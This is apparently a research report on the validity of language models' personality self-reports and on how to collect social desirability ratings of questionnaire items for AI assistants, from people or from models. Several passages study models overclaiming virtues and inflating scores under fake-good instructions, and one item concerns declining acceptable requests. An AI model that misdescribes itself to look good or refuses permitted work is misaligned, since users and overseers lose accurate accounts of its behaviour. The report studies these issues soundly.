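| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | 2.12–4.44 | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 1.81–4.35 | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Mean | | | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People and model judges agreed fairly well about how the models behave, with a mean correlation of .51. The models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only .09 on average, with a 95% interval from −.07 to .18. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as far more guarded than average.

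Unreliable human ratings explain only part of this gap. After Contreras corrected for unreliability, the correlations for every factor except Verbosity stayed between −.18 and .26. The correlation for Verbosity rose from .40 to .71, but the uncorrected figure is uncertain, with an interval from −.18 to .70. Models' self-reported Verbosity also correlated only weakly (.12) with the number of words they wrote.

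These figures are not conclusive about self-report, because 25 models are too few to estimate each factor's correlation precisely and many of the messages gave models little opportunity to show the behaviour in question. On the four messages designed to test caution, self-reported Guardedness correlated with human ratings at .35, although the interval included zero.

The raters also judged something narrower than the questionnaire covers. For Deference, they judged whether the AI had deferred to the user instead of offering its own judgement, but the items also cover using headings, matching the length of a response to the question and combining ideas from different fields. A low correlation could therefore mean that models describe themselves badly, or that Contreras's name for the factor does not fit its items well.

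The scenarios were meant to measure the same 12 dimensions as the Likert items, but the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with a mean correlation of −.07. Both sets of items are about things that language models do, so making items applicable to the models was not enough to get consistent answers.

### Why models and model judges agree on Responsiveness

Self-reported Responsiveness correlated at .53 with the model judges' ratings but at only .18 with people's ratings. The difference is statistically significant on its own (p = .04), but would not be after correction for testing all five factors. The correlation with the judges' ratings rose to .67 when Contreras adjusted for response length, formatting and exclamation marks, so these do not explain it.

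Contreras suggests that language models may learn a common standard of what a helpful assistant sounds like and use it both to describe themselves and to judge others. If that is right, a researcher who checked self-reports only against model judges could conclude that the questionnaire works when human ratings barely support it. As Contreras says, the evidence is only suggestive, because a single trait measured with error by all three methods could also produce these correlations.

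### Is there a "good assistant" factor?

Contreras describes Responsiveness as a broad "good assistant" factor. Its 29 items come from 11 of the 12 dimensions, and earlier Big Five studies of language models found a similar broad factor combining agreeableness and conscientiousness. Items about such different behaviours may correlate because the answers depend on how good each item sounds. Models with a stronger tendency to present themselves as good assistants would then score higher on all of them.

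It could also be a real trait. Developers train models to be helpful by broadly similar methods, and some may succeed better than others across many behaviours. The correlation of .59 between human and model judges shows that models differ in how well they respond to a user's particular situation. But if the questionnaire measured that difference, self-reports should have correlated with the human ratings at above .18, even allowing for the small sample.

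A third possible explanation is that Responsiveness largely measures how readily a model disagrees with statements in general. A model gets a high score by disagreeing with all 29 statements, including some that contradict each other. One is "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification." Another begins "I follow a user's instructions exactly as stated". A model that rejects both scores higher than one that agrees with both.

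*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* reports that models also often agreed with both an item and its opposite when the items were written for humans. Mixing positive and negative items normally guards against this. Contreras did so within each of the original 12 dimensions, but in the final questionnaire all the statements in each factor are scored in the same direction. A tendency to agree therefore raises a model's scores on Guardedness, Boldness and Verbosity and lowers its scores on Responsiveness and Deference.

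A general habit of agreeing would make some factors correlate positively and others negatively. The three strongest correlations all have the predicted sign: Responsiveness correlates at −.63 with Boldness and at .43 with Deference, and Deference correlates at −.64 with Guardedness. The other correlations are .28 or weaker in either direction, so this habit cannot explain everything. It could still have inflated the internal consistency of all five factors. Contreras raises this concern mainly about Boldness and Verbosity.

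The influence of desirability may be easier to find in the Deference scores. All 25 models scored below 2, which Contreras interprets as every model rejecting a deferential description of itself. Agreeing with the factor's 26 statements lowers the score, so each model's average agreement was at least 4.02 out of 5. Most of the statements are flattering, such as "I acknowledge errors directly and move on to the corrected information." The models did not agree this uniformly with the items in any other factor, so a general habit of agreeing is not enough to explain the result. Either of Edwards's two explanations, overclaiming or real virtue, could explain it.

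Having people rate how desirable each of the 100 items is for an AI would help separate these explanations. If desirability holds the Responsiveness factor together, raters should consider nearly all 29 of its statements undesirable, since the highest-scoring models reject them. Some of the statements make this seem unlikely. One describes giving the same feedback whether the user wants praise or criticism, which many people would probably admire in an assistant. If raters considered some of the statements desirable and others undesirable, a habit of agreeing or disagreeing would be the more likely explanation.

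## Asking people what is desirable in an AI

A literature search found no study that asked people to rate how desirable individual questionnaire answers would be in an AI system, though the search was not exhaustive and such a study may exist. The closest evidence comes from surveys about the ideal assistant, ratings of broad traits, and votes between chatbots. This evidence can't supply desirability values, but it shows what researchers would have to decide before collecting such ratings for AI, and which values are likely to change.

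### Naming the system and its role

Under the usual instruction, raters judge how desirable a characteristic is "for an adult person". Simply replacing "an adult person" with "an AI" would be too vague, because raters might imagine a customer service bot, a coding agent or a robot from a film. It would also change what "desirable for" means. Calmness is desirable for a person partly because it improves that person's own life. Raters judging an AI will probably think only of the people it deals with, so "desirable in" is clearer.

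An instruction for a general assistant could read:

> Imagine an AI assistant that answers questions from the public in a text chat. How desirable is it for this assistant to be as the statement describes, when the user has not asked for a particular style? Answer from 1 (very undesirable) to 9 (very desirable). If the statement could not describe such an assistant, choose "does not apply".

To measure how an answer's desirability differs between people and AI systems, researchers would also need new ratings for people, collected with matching wording. Otherwise, a difference from the older norms could come from the wording or the choice of raters.

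A survey question needs to name the AI's role because people want different things from different systems. In a survey for *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), 148 undergraduates imagined messaging two chatbots, a friend and a coach, about a personal problem and picked the three to five most important qualities of each. They associated the friend bot with warmth, humour and playfulness, and the coach bot with professionalism, reliability and a focus on goals. They valued active listening in both.

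Preferences also depend on the task. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026) compared the work tasks that people found most and least pointless, and found that workers more strongly favoured fast, simple, practical, decisive and rule-following agents for the most pointless ones. Language models' answers also depend on whom the question is about. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 chose pride more often as a quality to improve in "an AI assistant" than in itself.

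Raters also need to know whose standards to apply. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) had annotators identify the most socially desirable answer to each of 20 survey questions and instructed them to judge by the norms of the surveyed population, not their own views. This is harder when raters judge an AI's answers, because norms about how a chatbot should behave are recent and may not be widely shared. Asking raters for their own opinions avoids making them guess at those norms.

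### When an item does not apply

The "does not apply" option separates items that make no sense for an AI from items that raters consider neutral. Each item gets two results: the share of raters who chose "does not apply" and the average rating from everyone else. If 120 of 200 raters choose it, the average is based on the other 80, and with a standard deviation of 1.8, its standard error rises from 0.13 to 0.20. A bigger problem is that those 80 may be unusually willing to think of an AI in human terms and may judge it differently from the raters who opted out.

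There is evidence that a few people, such as the researchers themselves, cannot reliably judge which items apply to an AI. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, had three psychology students rate 300 items from human questionnaires on six properties, using seven-point scales. The students hardly agreed on how far an item depends on a human body, life history or society, scoring .098 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed much more on how socially desirable an item is, scoring .726.

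Of the ratings the search found, these come closest to rating how desirable individual items are for an AI. However, the students judged how favourably an item would portray "the respondent" under ordinary social norms, and the instructions did not say that the respondent was an AI, so the ratings are in effect for a human respondent.

The students also had to ignore whether a machine could have a functional equivalent of what the item described. A study of ratings for an AI would have to tell raters whether to consider such equivalents. If researchers want ratings of "I point out what could go wrong", they should print that statement instead of relying on raters to read it into "I worry about things".

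### Choosing the raters

The public, regular users, domain experts and developers' staff could all rate the same items for the same AI system, but their averages would measure different things.

| Raters | What their average estimates | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The public | What people in general approve of in an AI | Many have little experience of the system |
| Regular users | What people who use the system want from it | Omits people who avoid it, or whom it affects indirectly |
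| Domain experts, such as nurses | What works in a particular job | May not hold for other jobs |
| Developers' staff | What the makers are trying to build | A small group whose answers may follow company policy |

In a test for people, researchers can recruit raters from the same population as the respondents, so both groups plausibly have similar ideas of what looks good. No human raters come from the same population as a language model, so the choice of raters depends on what the ratings are for. A researcher who wants to know whether a model's self-description would appeal to users needs ratings from users. To predict which answers a model will choose to look good, the researcher needs the standard that the model learned in training. Developers' staff may come closer to that standard than the public does, but this is a guess. Researchers could also ask models for the ratings.

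Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, compared survey responses from 202 US workers and 197 developers about AI systems that might help with 171 work tasks. Both groups rated twelve traits on five-point scales between contrasting descriptions, such as straightforward and polite. Ranjit and colleagues then had the language model GPT-4o imitate both groups for 10,131 tasks in 19 economic sectors. The figures below come from those simulated ratings.

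| Workers preferred | Developers preferred | Sectors with a clear gap | Average gap in those sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | Polite | 16 | 1.62 |
| Tolerant | Strict | 5 | 0.89 |
| Practical | Imaginative | 2 | 0.85 |
| Flexible | Determined | 9 | 0.74 |

The disagreement over politeness was almost the same in the ratings from real people. The averages overstate the typical gap because they leave out sectors where the difference was small or uncertain. Also, workers were asked to describe the system they wanted, while developers were asked to describe the one they would design. Most of the developers were software, data, IT or machine-learning engineers who used AI in their work, so their answers may not represent the companies that train language models.

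*I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025) lists 12 desirable traits drawn from interviews with creators of human-like AI. "Personalized" and "uses natural language" were the most common, while "ethical" and "compassionate" came up less often. The creators build in these traits to make their products seem more human, so the list doesn't show that they consider ethics unimportant. A rating study would have asked every creator to rate every trait.

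### Averages that describe nobody

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, classified the qualities that 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries mentioned in instructions for an imaginary AI language model. Each worker had described in a few sentences how the model should always behave. Two human coders agreed only moderately (kappa = .49, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the percentages are approximate.

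Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other quality exceeded 23%. People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert consensus, and some wanted unpopular views that they thought others were suppressing. Because the question was open-ended, a low percentage doesn't mean that people consider a quality undesirable, since they may just not have thought of it.

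Opinions on whether an AI should seem human were split. Of the 229 people who mentioned it, 131 wanted it, 76 rejected it and 22 had mixed feelings. Scoring these answers as 1, −1 and 0 gives an average of

(131 − 76) / 229 = 0.24

Fewer than one in ten of these people gave a middle answer, even though the overall result looks like mild approval. Some of the others attached conditions, such as that an AI should "never sound human, unless otherwise asked". This is why the instruction suggested above specifies that the user has not requested a style.

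*From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split when people adjusted a chatbot for themselves. Sixty participants used eight sliders to set its personality during three conversations. In the conversation about coping with stress, 47% ended with a profile high on five dimensions, including liveliness and engagement, and another 38% with a profile high on helpfulness and low on most other dimensions. A chatbot set to the average would be moderately lively and would suit neither group.

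In both studies, people within a single sample disagreed, so reporting the public and developers separately would not have revealed the disagreement. To show it, researchers would need to publish the full distribution of ratings for each item, or at least the variance, as Anderson did for his trait words. If they also kept each rater's answers together, they could calculate the agreement indices that Pavlov and colleagues recommend.

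### Ideal traits, preferred products and desirable items

In *Personality & AI*, Guingrich and Pronin (2022) registered a plan for the most direct comparison between AI systems and people. Participants would rate an ideal AI, an ideal human, God as an ideal figure, and real humans on a short Big Five scale. Guingrich and Pronin would then calculate how far the ratings of the ideal AI differed from those of each of the others. A search for the results found only the registration.

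Even if the results were available, they would differ from desirability values. A rating of an ideal AI measures how much of a trait is best, while a desirability value measures how good or bad it is to fit a particular statement. Someone who rates the ideal AI 3 out of 5 for humour may think that a humourless assistant and one that jokes constantly would both be bad. The middle of a desirability scale means that the rater considers the item neither good nor bad. The difference matters because people sometimes want moderation. According to *Understanding Communication Preferences of Information Workers in Engagement with Text-Based Conversational Agents* (2024), office workers avoided very high levels of human-like traits in chatbots but rarely wanted to eliminate them completely.

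The two-ended scales that Ranjit and colleagues used are also limited because they show only which of two traits a worker prefers. A worker who prefers a straightforward system to a polite one has not called politeness undesirable. In the instructions that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed, 331 people asked for politeness and only four asked for the opposite. On a desirability scale, both "I am polite" and "I get straight to the point" might get high values.

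Preferences between products are an even less direct measure of item desirability. On the website Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. *The silicon service spectrum* (2024) analysed votes from spring 2023 on 17 chatbots and found that two dimensions, warmth and competence, largely explained people's preferences. A vote applies to a whole answer, including its accuracy, length and layout, so it can't show how much any single trait contributed.

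Researchers can compare many votes to estimate which features tend to win, but the results may conflict with what people say they want. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena votes favoured more confident answers, with a strength of 0.10, and slightly penalised answers that acknowledged limitations or uncertainty, at −0.05. Yet many participants in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study asked for an AI that admits when it is unsure. The two results are compatible. Someone choosing between two answers may not know which is correct and may take confidence as a sign of knowledge. The same person, thinking about how an assistant should behave in general, may remember being misled by a confident mistake. Rating desirability is closer to thinking about an assistant's general behaviour than to choosing between two answers.

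### Five ways a value can change

Let *d*ₚ be an item's person-target value and *d*ₐ its AI-target value, both on the nine-point scale with 5 as neutral. Researchers could classify each item by checking the following conditions in order and stopping at the first that holds:

1. The item is meaningless if most raters choose "does not apply".
2. It is disputed if large groups of raters place it on opposite sides of 5 for an AI.
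3. Its value is reversed if *d*ₚ and *d*ₐ are clearly on opposite sides of 5.
4. Its value is weakened if both are on the same side but *d*ₐ is clearly closer to 5.
5. Its value is unchanged if the difference is within a tolerance chosen beforehand.

The order matters because a disputed item with an average near 5 could otherwise look weakened. These cases also do not cover values that may become stronger. Admitting uncertainty, for example, may matter more in a machine that answers questions for millions of people.

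The table gives one possible example of each case. All five placements are hypotheses, since nobody appears to have collected the ratings that would test them.

| Case | Example | Expected value for an adult | Expected value for an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | "I pay attention to details" | High | High |
| Weakened | "I start conversations" | Fairly high | Near neutral |
| Reversed | "I seek to influence others" | Slightly positive | Low |
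| Disputed | "I joke with people" | Fairly high | High for some raters, low for others |
| Meaningless | "I rarely have time for a haircut" | Slightly negative | None |

Attention to detail seems the safest of these to rate as desirable. *Developing a Personality Model for Speech-based Conversational Agents Using the Psycholexical Approach* (2020) grouped words that describe voice assistants, and "accurate" and "thorough" fell among positive terms about doing the job well.

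The case for weakening is less clear. In the Chatbot Arena votes that *Feedback Forensics* analysed, answers that ended with a follow-up question did slightly worse (strength −0.03), so users may not especially value an assistant that prompts more conversation. But people like extroverted robots, according to a news summary in WBHM's *personality tests*. Starting conversations may also seem helpful in a companion but intrusive in a search tool, which would make the item disputed.

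The best evidence for a reversal concerns influence. Of the 282 people who mentioned it in their instructions, 265 did not want an AI to influence users and 12 did. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale counted complaints about political and other bias in the same category, so some of the 265 may have objected more to slanted answers than to persuasion. The positive value for an adult is also an assumption, based on the idea that people often admire leadership.

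*Eliciting and Analysing Users' Envisioned Dialogues with Perfect Voice Assistants* (2021), which predates the current chatbots, asked people to write dialogues with a perfect voice assistant. Most imagined it as smart and proactive, but they differed over whether it should joke or express opinions.

### Three items that are hard to place

"Worry about things" is a standard neuroticism item, and worrying is probably somewhat undesirable for an adult. For an AI, the evidence supports several possible ratings. In the 2020 study of voice assistants, the researchers grouped "nervous" and "anxious" with other negative words under the label "unstable", which suggests that the item should also rate low for an AI. The participants who adjusted chatbot sliders were least likely to select neuroticism and instability when asked which traits were noticeable or relevant. The question did not separate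 inapplicable traits from unwanted ones, so the participants could have meant either. Dregger and colleagues similarly cite a study in which experts considered neuroticism and openness less relevant to chatbot design than other traits.

Some people may even find worry appealing in a machine. Greenfieldboyce (2025) reported for the US broadcaster NPR on a University of Chicago study in which neurotic traits made a robot seem more relatable. A relatable trait is not necessarily desirable, though, and findings about a robot that people meet in person may not apply to a text assistant. Most plausibly, many raters would choose "does not apply" for an item about worry, and most of the others would rate it undesirable. A test builder who found this pattern should leave the item out, because its average would represent only the raters willing to imagine a worried machine.

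The item "Enjoy wild flights of fantasy" measures openness, whose value for an AI probably depends on the role. Among the people who wrote instructions for an AI, 131 asked for creativity or curiosity and only three rejected it. Chatbot Arena votes also slightly favoured more creative answers (strength 0.07). But the workers in the study by Ranjit and colleagues preferred practical systems, while developers preferred imaginative ones. The simulated gap reached 1.09 points in production jobs, which include monitoring power plant equipment.

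The wording adds to the problem when the respondent is an AI. "Wild flights of fantasy" could suggest a model that invents facts, which is one of the most common complaints about chatbots, and "enjoy" may lead some raters to choose "does not apply". Raters would plausibly find the item desirable in a tool for writing fiction, find it undesirable in one that summarises medical records, and disagree about it for a general assistant. Stating the AI's role in the instruction might resolve most of this disagreement.

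"I state things plainly without qualifying language" is an AI-directed item, and a role description probably would not settle how desirable it is. The workers' preference for straightforward systems and the votes for confident answers suggest that it is desirable, but the many requests for an AI that admits uncertainty suggest the opposite. The item would therefore most likely be classed as disputed, though raters may disagree more about what it means than about what they want. Some will think of an assistant that leaves out pointless disclaimers, and others of one that hides its doubts.

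Researchers could test this by splitting the item in two, for example into "I leave out caveats that would not affect the user's decision" and "I leave out caveats even when I am unsure of the answer". If raters agree that the first is good and the second is bad, the original item was ambiguous and needs rewriting. If they still disagree about either version, people want different things from an AI, and no single desirability value can represent their views.

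## Collecting desirability ratings from language models

Rating studies with people are slow and expensive, and researchers need a new one for every new set of items or kind of respondent. Language models can rate a hundred items in minutes. Researchers have obtained desirability ratings from models either by training a model to predict human averages or by giving a general-purpose model the instructions that a human rater would get. Both methods have so far produced ratings of how desirable items are for a person, and no published study appears to have asked models to rate individual questionnaire items for an AI system.

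### Training a model on human ratings

In 2023, Hommel searched 234 publications for desirability ratings and found usable data in 14 of them. Hommel started with a small language model that other researchers had trained to classify tweets as positive, neutral or negative, modified it to produce a single number, and trained it on 2,740 items and adjectives with their average human ratings. Because such a model interprets words in context, Hommel put each adjective into a sentence, such as "A person is gullible."

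Hommel then compared the model's predictions with human ratings of 521 other items and adjectives, and the two correlated at .80. The correlation was .66 for a version trained only on sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text sounds. The .80 may be slightly too high, because the 521 texts included a validation set, which researchers normally use to decide when to stop training.

Sentiment is a good but imperfect guide to desirability. Most admirable traits sound pleasant, but "I miss my late father" is sad without reflecting badly on anyone, and "I love getting my own way" sounds cheerful but describes an unattractive trait. Plisiecki and colleagues had their three students rate the two properties separately, then used the ratings to explain which items separated 50 language models along the main dimension of their answers. When they analysed all six rated properties together, social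 desirability was still clearly related to that dimension, but pleasantness was not.

Hommel counted an error as large if it was at least twice the standard deviation of the trained model's errors. The model made errors that large on 31 of the 521 texts, or 6%. For example, people rated "self-centered" far lower than the model predicted. About 5% of errors would be that large if they followed a normal distribution, so these cases may be the extremes of ordinary error and not a separate kind of failure. Hommel found no clear pattern in them.

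The predictions explained 63% of the variance in human ratings, so the standard deviation of their ordinary errors was about √0.37, or 0.61, times that of the ratings. If the ratings in a pool have a standard deviation of 2 points on a nine-point scale, a typical error is about 1.2 points. The predictions are therefore accurate enough to screen out very flattering items, but too imprecise to find two that are equally flattering.

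The method also needs human ratings to learn from. Hommel (2024), in *The Advent of Transformer Models in Psychometrics*, cautions that the model started with an advantage because sentiment is so close to desirability, and that other properties of items may be harder to learn. Desirability for an AI is probably one of these harder properties. The model could rate "An AI assistant is gullible", but none of its training ratings concerned an AI, so the result would mostly reflect what people think of gullible people.

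### Prompting a general model

Prompting needs no training data. In February 2026, Okada and colleagues used it to rate the 100 statements in a public-domain Big Five inventory. Their raters were OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the instruction asked how desirable each characteristic is "for an adult person", from 1 to 9. They collected the ratings as follows:

1. They shuffled the 100 statements and divided them into four blocks of 25.
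2. They sent each block to the model as a separate request, with no earlier conversation, and asked for exactly 25 whole numbers in the same order.
3. They checked that each reply contained 25 digits from 1 to 9, and repeated the request once if it did not.
4. They did this 30 times for each model, with a new random order each time.
5. They averaged the 60 resulting ratings of each statement.

Each model therefore answered 120 requests and gave 3,000 ratings. These are some of the averages.

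| Statement | Average rating for an adult |
|---|---|
| Remain calm under pressure | 9.00 |
| Pay attention to details | 8.17 |
| Am the life of the party | 6.47 |
| Enjoy wild flights of fantasy | 6.45 |
| Don't talk a lot | 4.98 |
| Worry about things | 2.70 |
| Cut others to pieces | 1.00 |

An average of 9.00 means that all 60 ratings were 9. "Respect others", "Treat all people equally" and "Complete tasks successfully" also averaged 9.00. People are rarely so unanimous. Anderson's raters differed somewhat even on "sincere", one of the words they agreed on most. When several statements reach the top of the scale, the ratings cannot show whether one is more desirable than another.

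Rating 25 statements in one request takes fewer requests than rating them separately, but the other statements in a block may influence each rating. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) recommend presenting the list in two different orders and correlating the results, in their guide to collecting word ratings from models, *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*. A correlation below .96 suggests that the other items in the list affect the ratings. Okada and colleagues used a new order every time, and their repetitions correlated at about .98 on average, so their ratings pass this check.

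Conde and colleagues also compared prompting models with training them to rate how familiar English words are. Ratings from prompted models correlated with human ratings at .8, and those from specially trained models at .9. Training may improve desirability ratings too, but only where human ratings already exist.

Tu, Shi and Zheng replaced experts' coarse desirability ratings with finer ones from language models in forced-choice tests for people. Their system measured traits better than the methods they compared it with, but they also changed how the tests were scored, so the improvement may not come from the ratings.

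### What thirty repetitions can show

Okada and colleagues measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which here is roughly the share of variation in single ratings that comes from differences between statements rather than between repetitions. It was .980 for Gemini and .975 for GPT-5. The two models' average ratings correlated at .993.

These correlations look almost perfect partly because the statements range from cruelty to respect. The 60 statements whose values Okada and colleagues published have a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. If we assume that all 100 statements are spread equally widely, we can convert the correlations into points on the nine-point scale.

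| Source of variation | Calculation | Typical size in points |
|---|---|---|
| One repetition by Gemini | 2.9 × √0.020 | 0.41 |
| Average of 30 repetitions by Gemini | 0.41 / √30 | 0.07 |
| Difference between the two models' averages | 2.9 × √(2 × 0.007) | 0.34 |

The variation in the last row leaves out any tendency of one model to rate everything higher. It is several times larger than the variation left after 30 repetitions, so most of it must be real disagreement between the models, which more repetitions would not remove.

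More repetitions do not help because a model's runs are not independent raters. People's errors partly cancel in the average because each person brings different experience to an item. The 30 runs of GPT-5 all use the same trained network, so if it overrates "Rarely get irritated" compared with people, every run will tend to do so. Dividing by √60, as if the ratings came from 60 people, would greatly understate the uncertainty about what people think.

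Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured this dependence in a task with known answers. Seven openly available models judged ten times whether a response agreed with a reference answer. If the correlation between repeated judgements of an item is ρ, then *N* judgements carry as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. On a set of items with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, ρ ranged from .50 to .93, so ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. With ρ at .50, even an unlimited number would be worth only two.

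This formula requires the correlation that remains after accounting for the true values, so using the .98 from the desirability study would be a mistake. That figure is high largely because some statements really are more desirable than others, as a good rating study should find. Estimating the remaining correlation for desirability requires an outside standard, such as human ratings.

A stable answer can also be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which models answered difficult science questions 50 times each. OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Desirability ratings have no answer key, so similar errors would be harder to notice.

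The stability of a model's ratings across runs also doesn't measure how much people disagree. The agreement indices that Pavlov and colleagues recommend must be calculated from ratings by different people, not from repeated runs.

### When two models agree

Agreement between GPT-5 and Gemini is better evidence than agreement between runs of either model. Different companies trained them, so ratings they agree on are less likely to reflect one company's choices. But both models learned from large amounts of human text, much of it probably the same, and both may have seen published desirability norms.

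*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often make the same mistakes on other tasks, and that the overlap is greater between more accurate models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of .39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges by the formula above. Two models with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 1.4. The correlation could be higher or lower for desirability ratings, but two models should not count as two fully independent opinions.

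Agreement can also depend on the wording. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) distinguishes consistency across repetitions, across models and across prompts. Okada and colleagues report the first two, but they used only one wording for the statements. A small change in a question can change the answer a lot. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) reports that a model gave 80 as the average number of times a person checks a phone in a day, but 30 as the ideal number. If a rating prompt doesn't make clear whether the model should give the average or the ideal, the model may give either, or something in between.

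### Asking about an AI assistant

Replacing "for an adult person" with "for an AI assistant" to collect AI-target ratings would make the prompt that Okada and colleagues used contradict itself, because it opens by describing the statements as "characteristics of people". The prompt would also require a number for every item, so it needs the same "does not apply" option as a survey of people.

It is harder to know what a rating measures. In the original prompt, the researchers asked for "your opinion", although they wanted values that reflect general human norms. When the respondent is an adult, the model's opinion and the human norm may be close enough that the difference matters little. When the respondent is an AI assistant, a rating could reflect what people think, what the model's developer wants or what the model prefers, and these may differ. Researchers can ask for each one separately.

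| What the rating should report | Possible wording | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Human opinion | "What average rating would adults who use chatbots every week give this statement?" | Ratings from those people |
| The developer's norms | "How desirable would the company that trained you consider this in an AI assistant?" | The company's published guidelines, or ratings from its staff |
| The model's own preference | "How desirable do you consider this in an AI assistant, whatever users or your developer think?" | The model's choices in other tasks |

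Two studies offer templates for these wordings. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) asked participants how socially appropriate various choices would be for a human or for a language model. It paid a £0.50 bonus for giving the most common answer, which encouraged people to report the general view and not just their own. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) has language models play a card game and asks them separately whether a policy "would be a good approach for me" and whether there is an outside expectation to follow it.

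A model may answer the same question even when the wording changes. Developers train models to behave in certain ways, so a model's stated preference may repeat the developer's norms. Asking the model how it arrived at a rating does not reliably show whether this happened. Conde and colleagues warn that such explanations may describe what a model ought to consider, regardless of how it produced the number.

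The closest existing test is Yazan's experiment, in which four models compared every possible pair of 32 qualities and chose which of the two a future update should improve. Yazan varied whether the update was for "you" or "an AI assistant", and whether the question asked what "you" or "the developers" should choose. Each change of wording could make a quality more or less popular in 128 cases, one for each quality in each model.

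| Change in wording | Significant shifts out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Update for "an AI assistant" instead of "you" | 16 |
| Choice by "the developers" instead of "you" | 3 |

Replacing "you" with "an AI assistant" sometimes changed models' choices substantially. Google's Gemma 4 chose satisfaction with what it is in 8% of comparisons when the update was for itself and in 42% when it was for an AI assistant. Researchers should therefore not assume that a model's ratings "for an AI assistant" match the ratings it would give for itself.

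The small effect of mentioning developers is harder to interpret. The models' preferences may match what they have learned about developers' norms. But the models were asked what developers *should* choose, which they may still answer with their own view. Asking what developers *would* choose might produce a larger difference.

Yazan's results cannot serve as desirability values, because a model might think pride is desirable but already sufficient, and so choose to improve something else. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B, also changed nearly half of their choices when the options swapped places. Yazan presented every pair in both orders, so the order effect did not favour particular qualities, but it suggests that many of the preferences were weak.

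Researchers could check whether a prompt separates human opinion, developers' norms and the model's preference by including items on which they expect the three to differ. One candidate from Contreras's questionnaire is "I decline requests that others might consider acceptable", which a company worried about misuse may rate higher than users do. If a model rated such items the same under all three wordings, researchers would have reason to doubt that it was answering three different questions.

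### Rating items and then answering them

Okada and colleagues used the ratings from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to build a forced-choice test, then gave it to nine models. The models answered as invented human characters, so person-target ratings were the right kind. But the nine included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose ratings had helped determine which answers counted as equally desirable.

A good reason to collect ratings from language models is that GPT-5's own ratings may be the best available guide to what it will choose when told to make a good impression, even if people would disagree with those ratings. Contreras's study offers weak support for the idea that models share a standard, since models' descriptions of their own responsiveness matched model judges' ratings better than they matched people's.

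The argument depends on a model using the same standard when it rates answers as when it gives them. Researchers can test this by checking whether its ratings predict which Likert items it answers more favourably under a fake-good instruction. If they do, the ratings reflect something about how the model tries to look good, though they may still be poor estimates of what people admire.

The design becomes circular when researchers treat the test result as evidence that the ratings are correct. Suppose GPT-5 rates two statements 7.5 each and then has to choose between them. Because the ratings are equal, telling it to make a good impression barely changes its answers, and the test appears to resist faking. This would happen even if people considered one statement much more flattering, because the result only shows that GPT-5's choices are consistent with its ratings.

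Comparisons between models can also be unfair. A model from another company might rate the same two statements 8.5 and 6.5. Under the fake-good instruction it would favour the first, and researchers might conclude that it is more inclined to fake than GPT-5. But the difference could arise because the statements were matched using GPT-5's ratings rather than the other model's.

The study's nine models allow only a partial check. Six came from OpenAI or Google, the companies whose models supplied the ratings, and the other three were versions of Anthropic's Claude. A stronger design would be to have models from each company rate the items, build a separate test from each set of ratings, and give every test to every model. If models inflated their scores less on tests built from ratings by their own company's models, that would be evidence that standards differ between companies and that the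 choice of rater affected the results.

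## How far human and model ratings agree

For single words that describe people, average ratings from language models correlate with average human ratings at .95. Okada and colleagues made this comparison to check the ratings they had collected from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation is strong evidence that the models' ratings separate admirable qualities from bad ones, but weaker evidence that they show which of two admirable qualities people admire more, which a test builder needs for matching. No comparable check exists for ratings of an AI respondent.

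### The comparison with human norms

The human ratings come from the English version of the Aachen list. For *An English list of trait words*, Britz, Rader and colleagues (2022) collected social desirability ratings from 407 adults in the United States on a scale from −3 to +3. Okada and colleagues drew 100 of the list's 500 words at random. Each model rated these words ten times, following the same procedure used for the questionnaire items, again "for an adult person". The researchers then compared the model's average rating for each word with the human average.

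| Model | Correlation with human averages | 95% interval | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | .950 | .927 to .966 | .943 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .950 | .926 to .966 | .947 |

These figures are well above the .80 that Hommel's specially trained model achieved. They also compare well with the .95 correlation that Britz and colleagues found between their own human ratings of desirability and those in EMOTE, a separate database. When women and men answered the same question in the same study, their average ratings correlated at .99, so people can agree with each other more closely than the models agreed with them. Some of this gap may arise because the human raters judged what society considers desirable, while the prompt asked the models for their own opinion.

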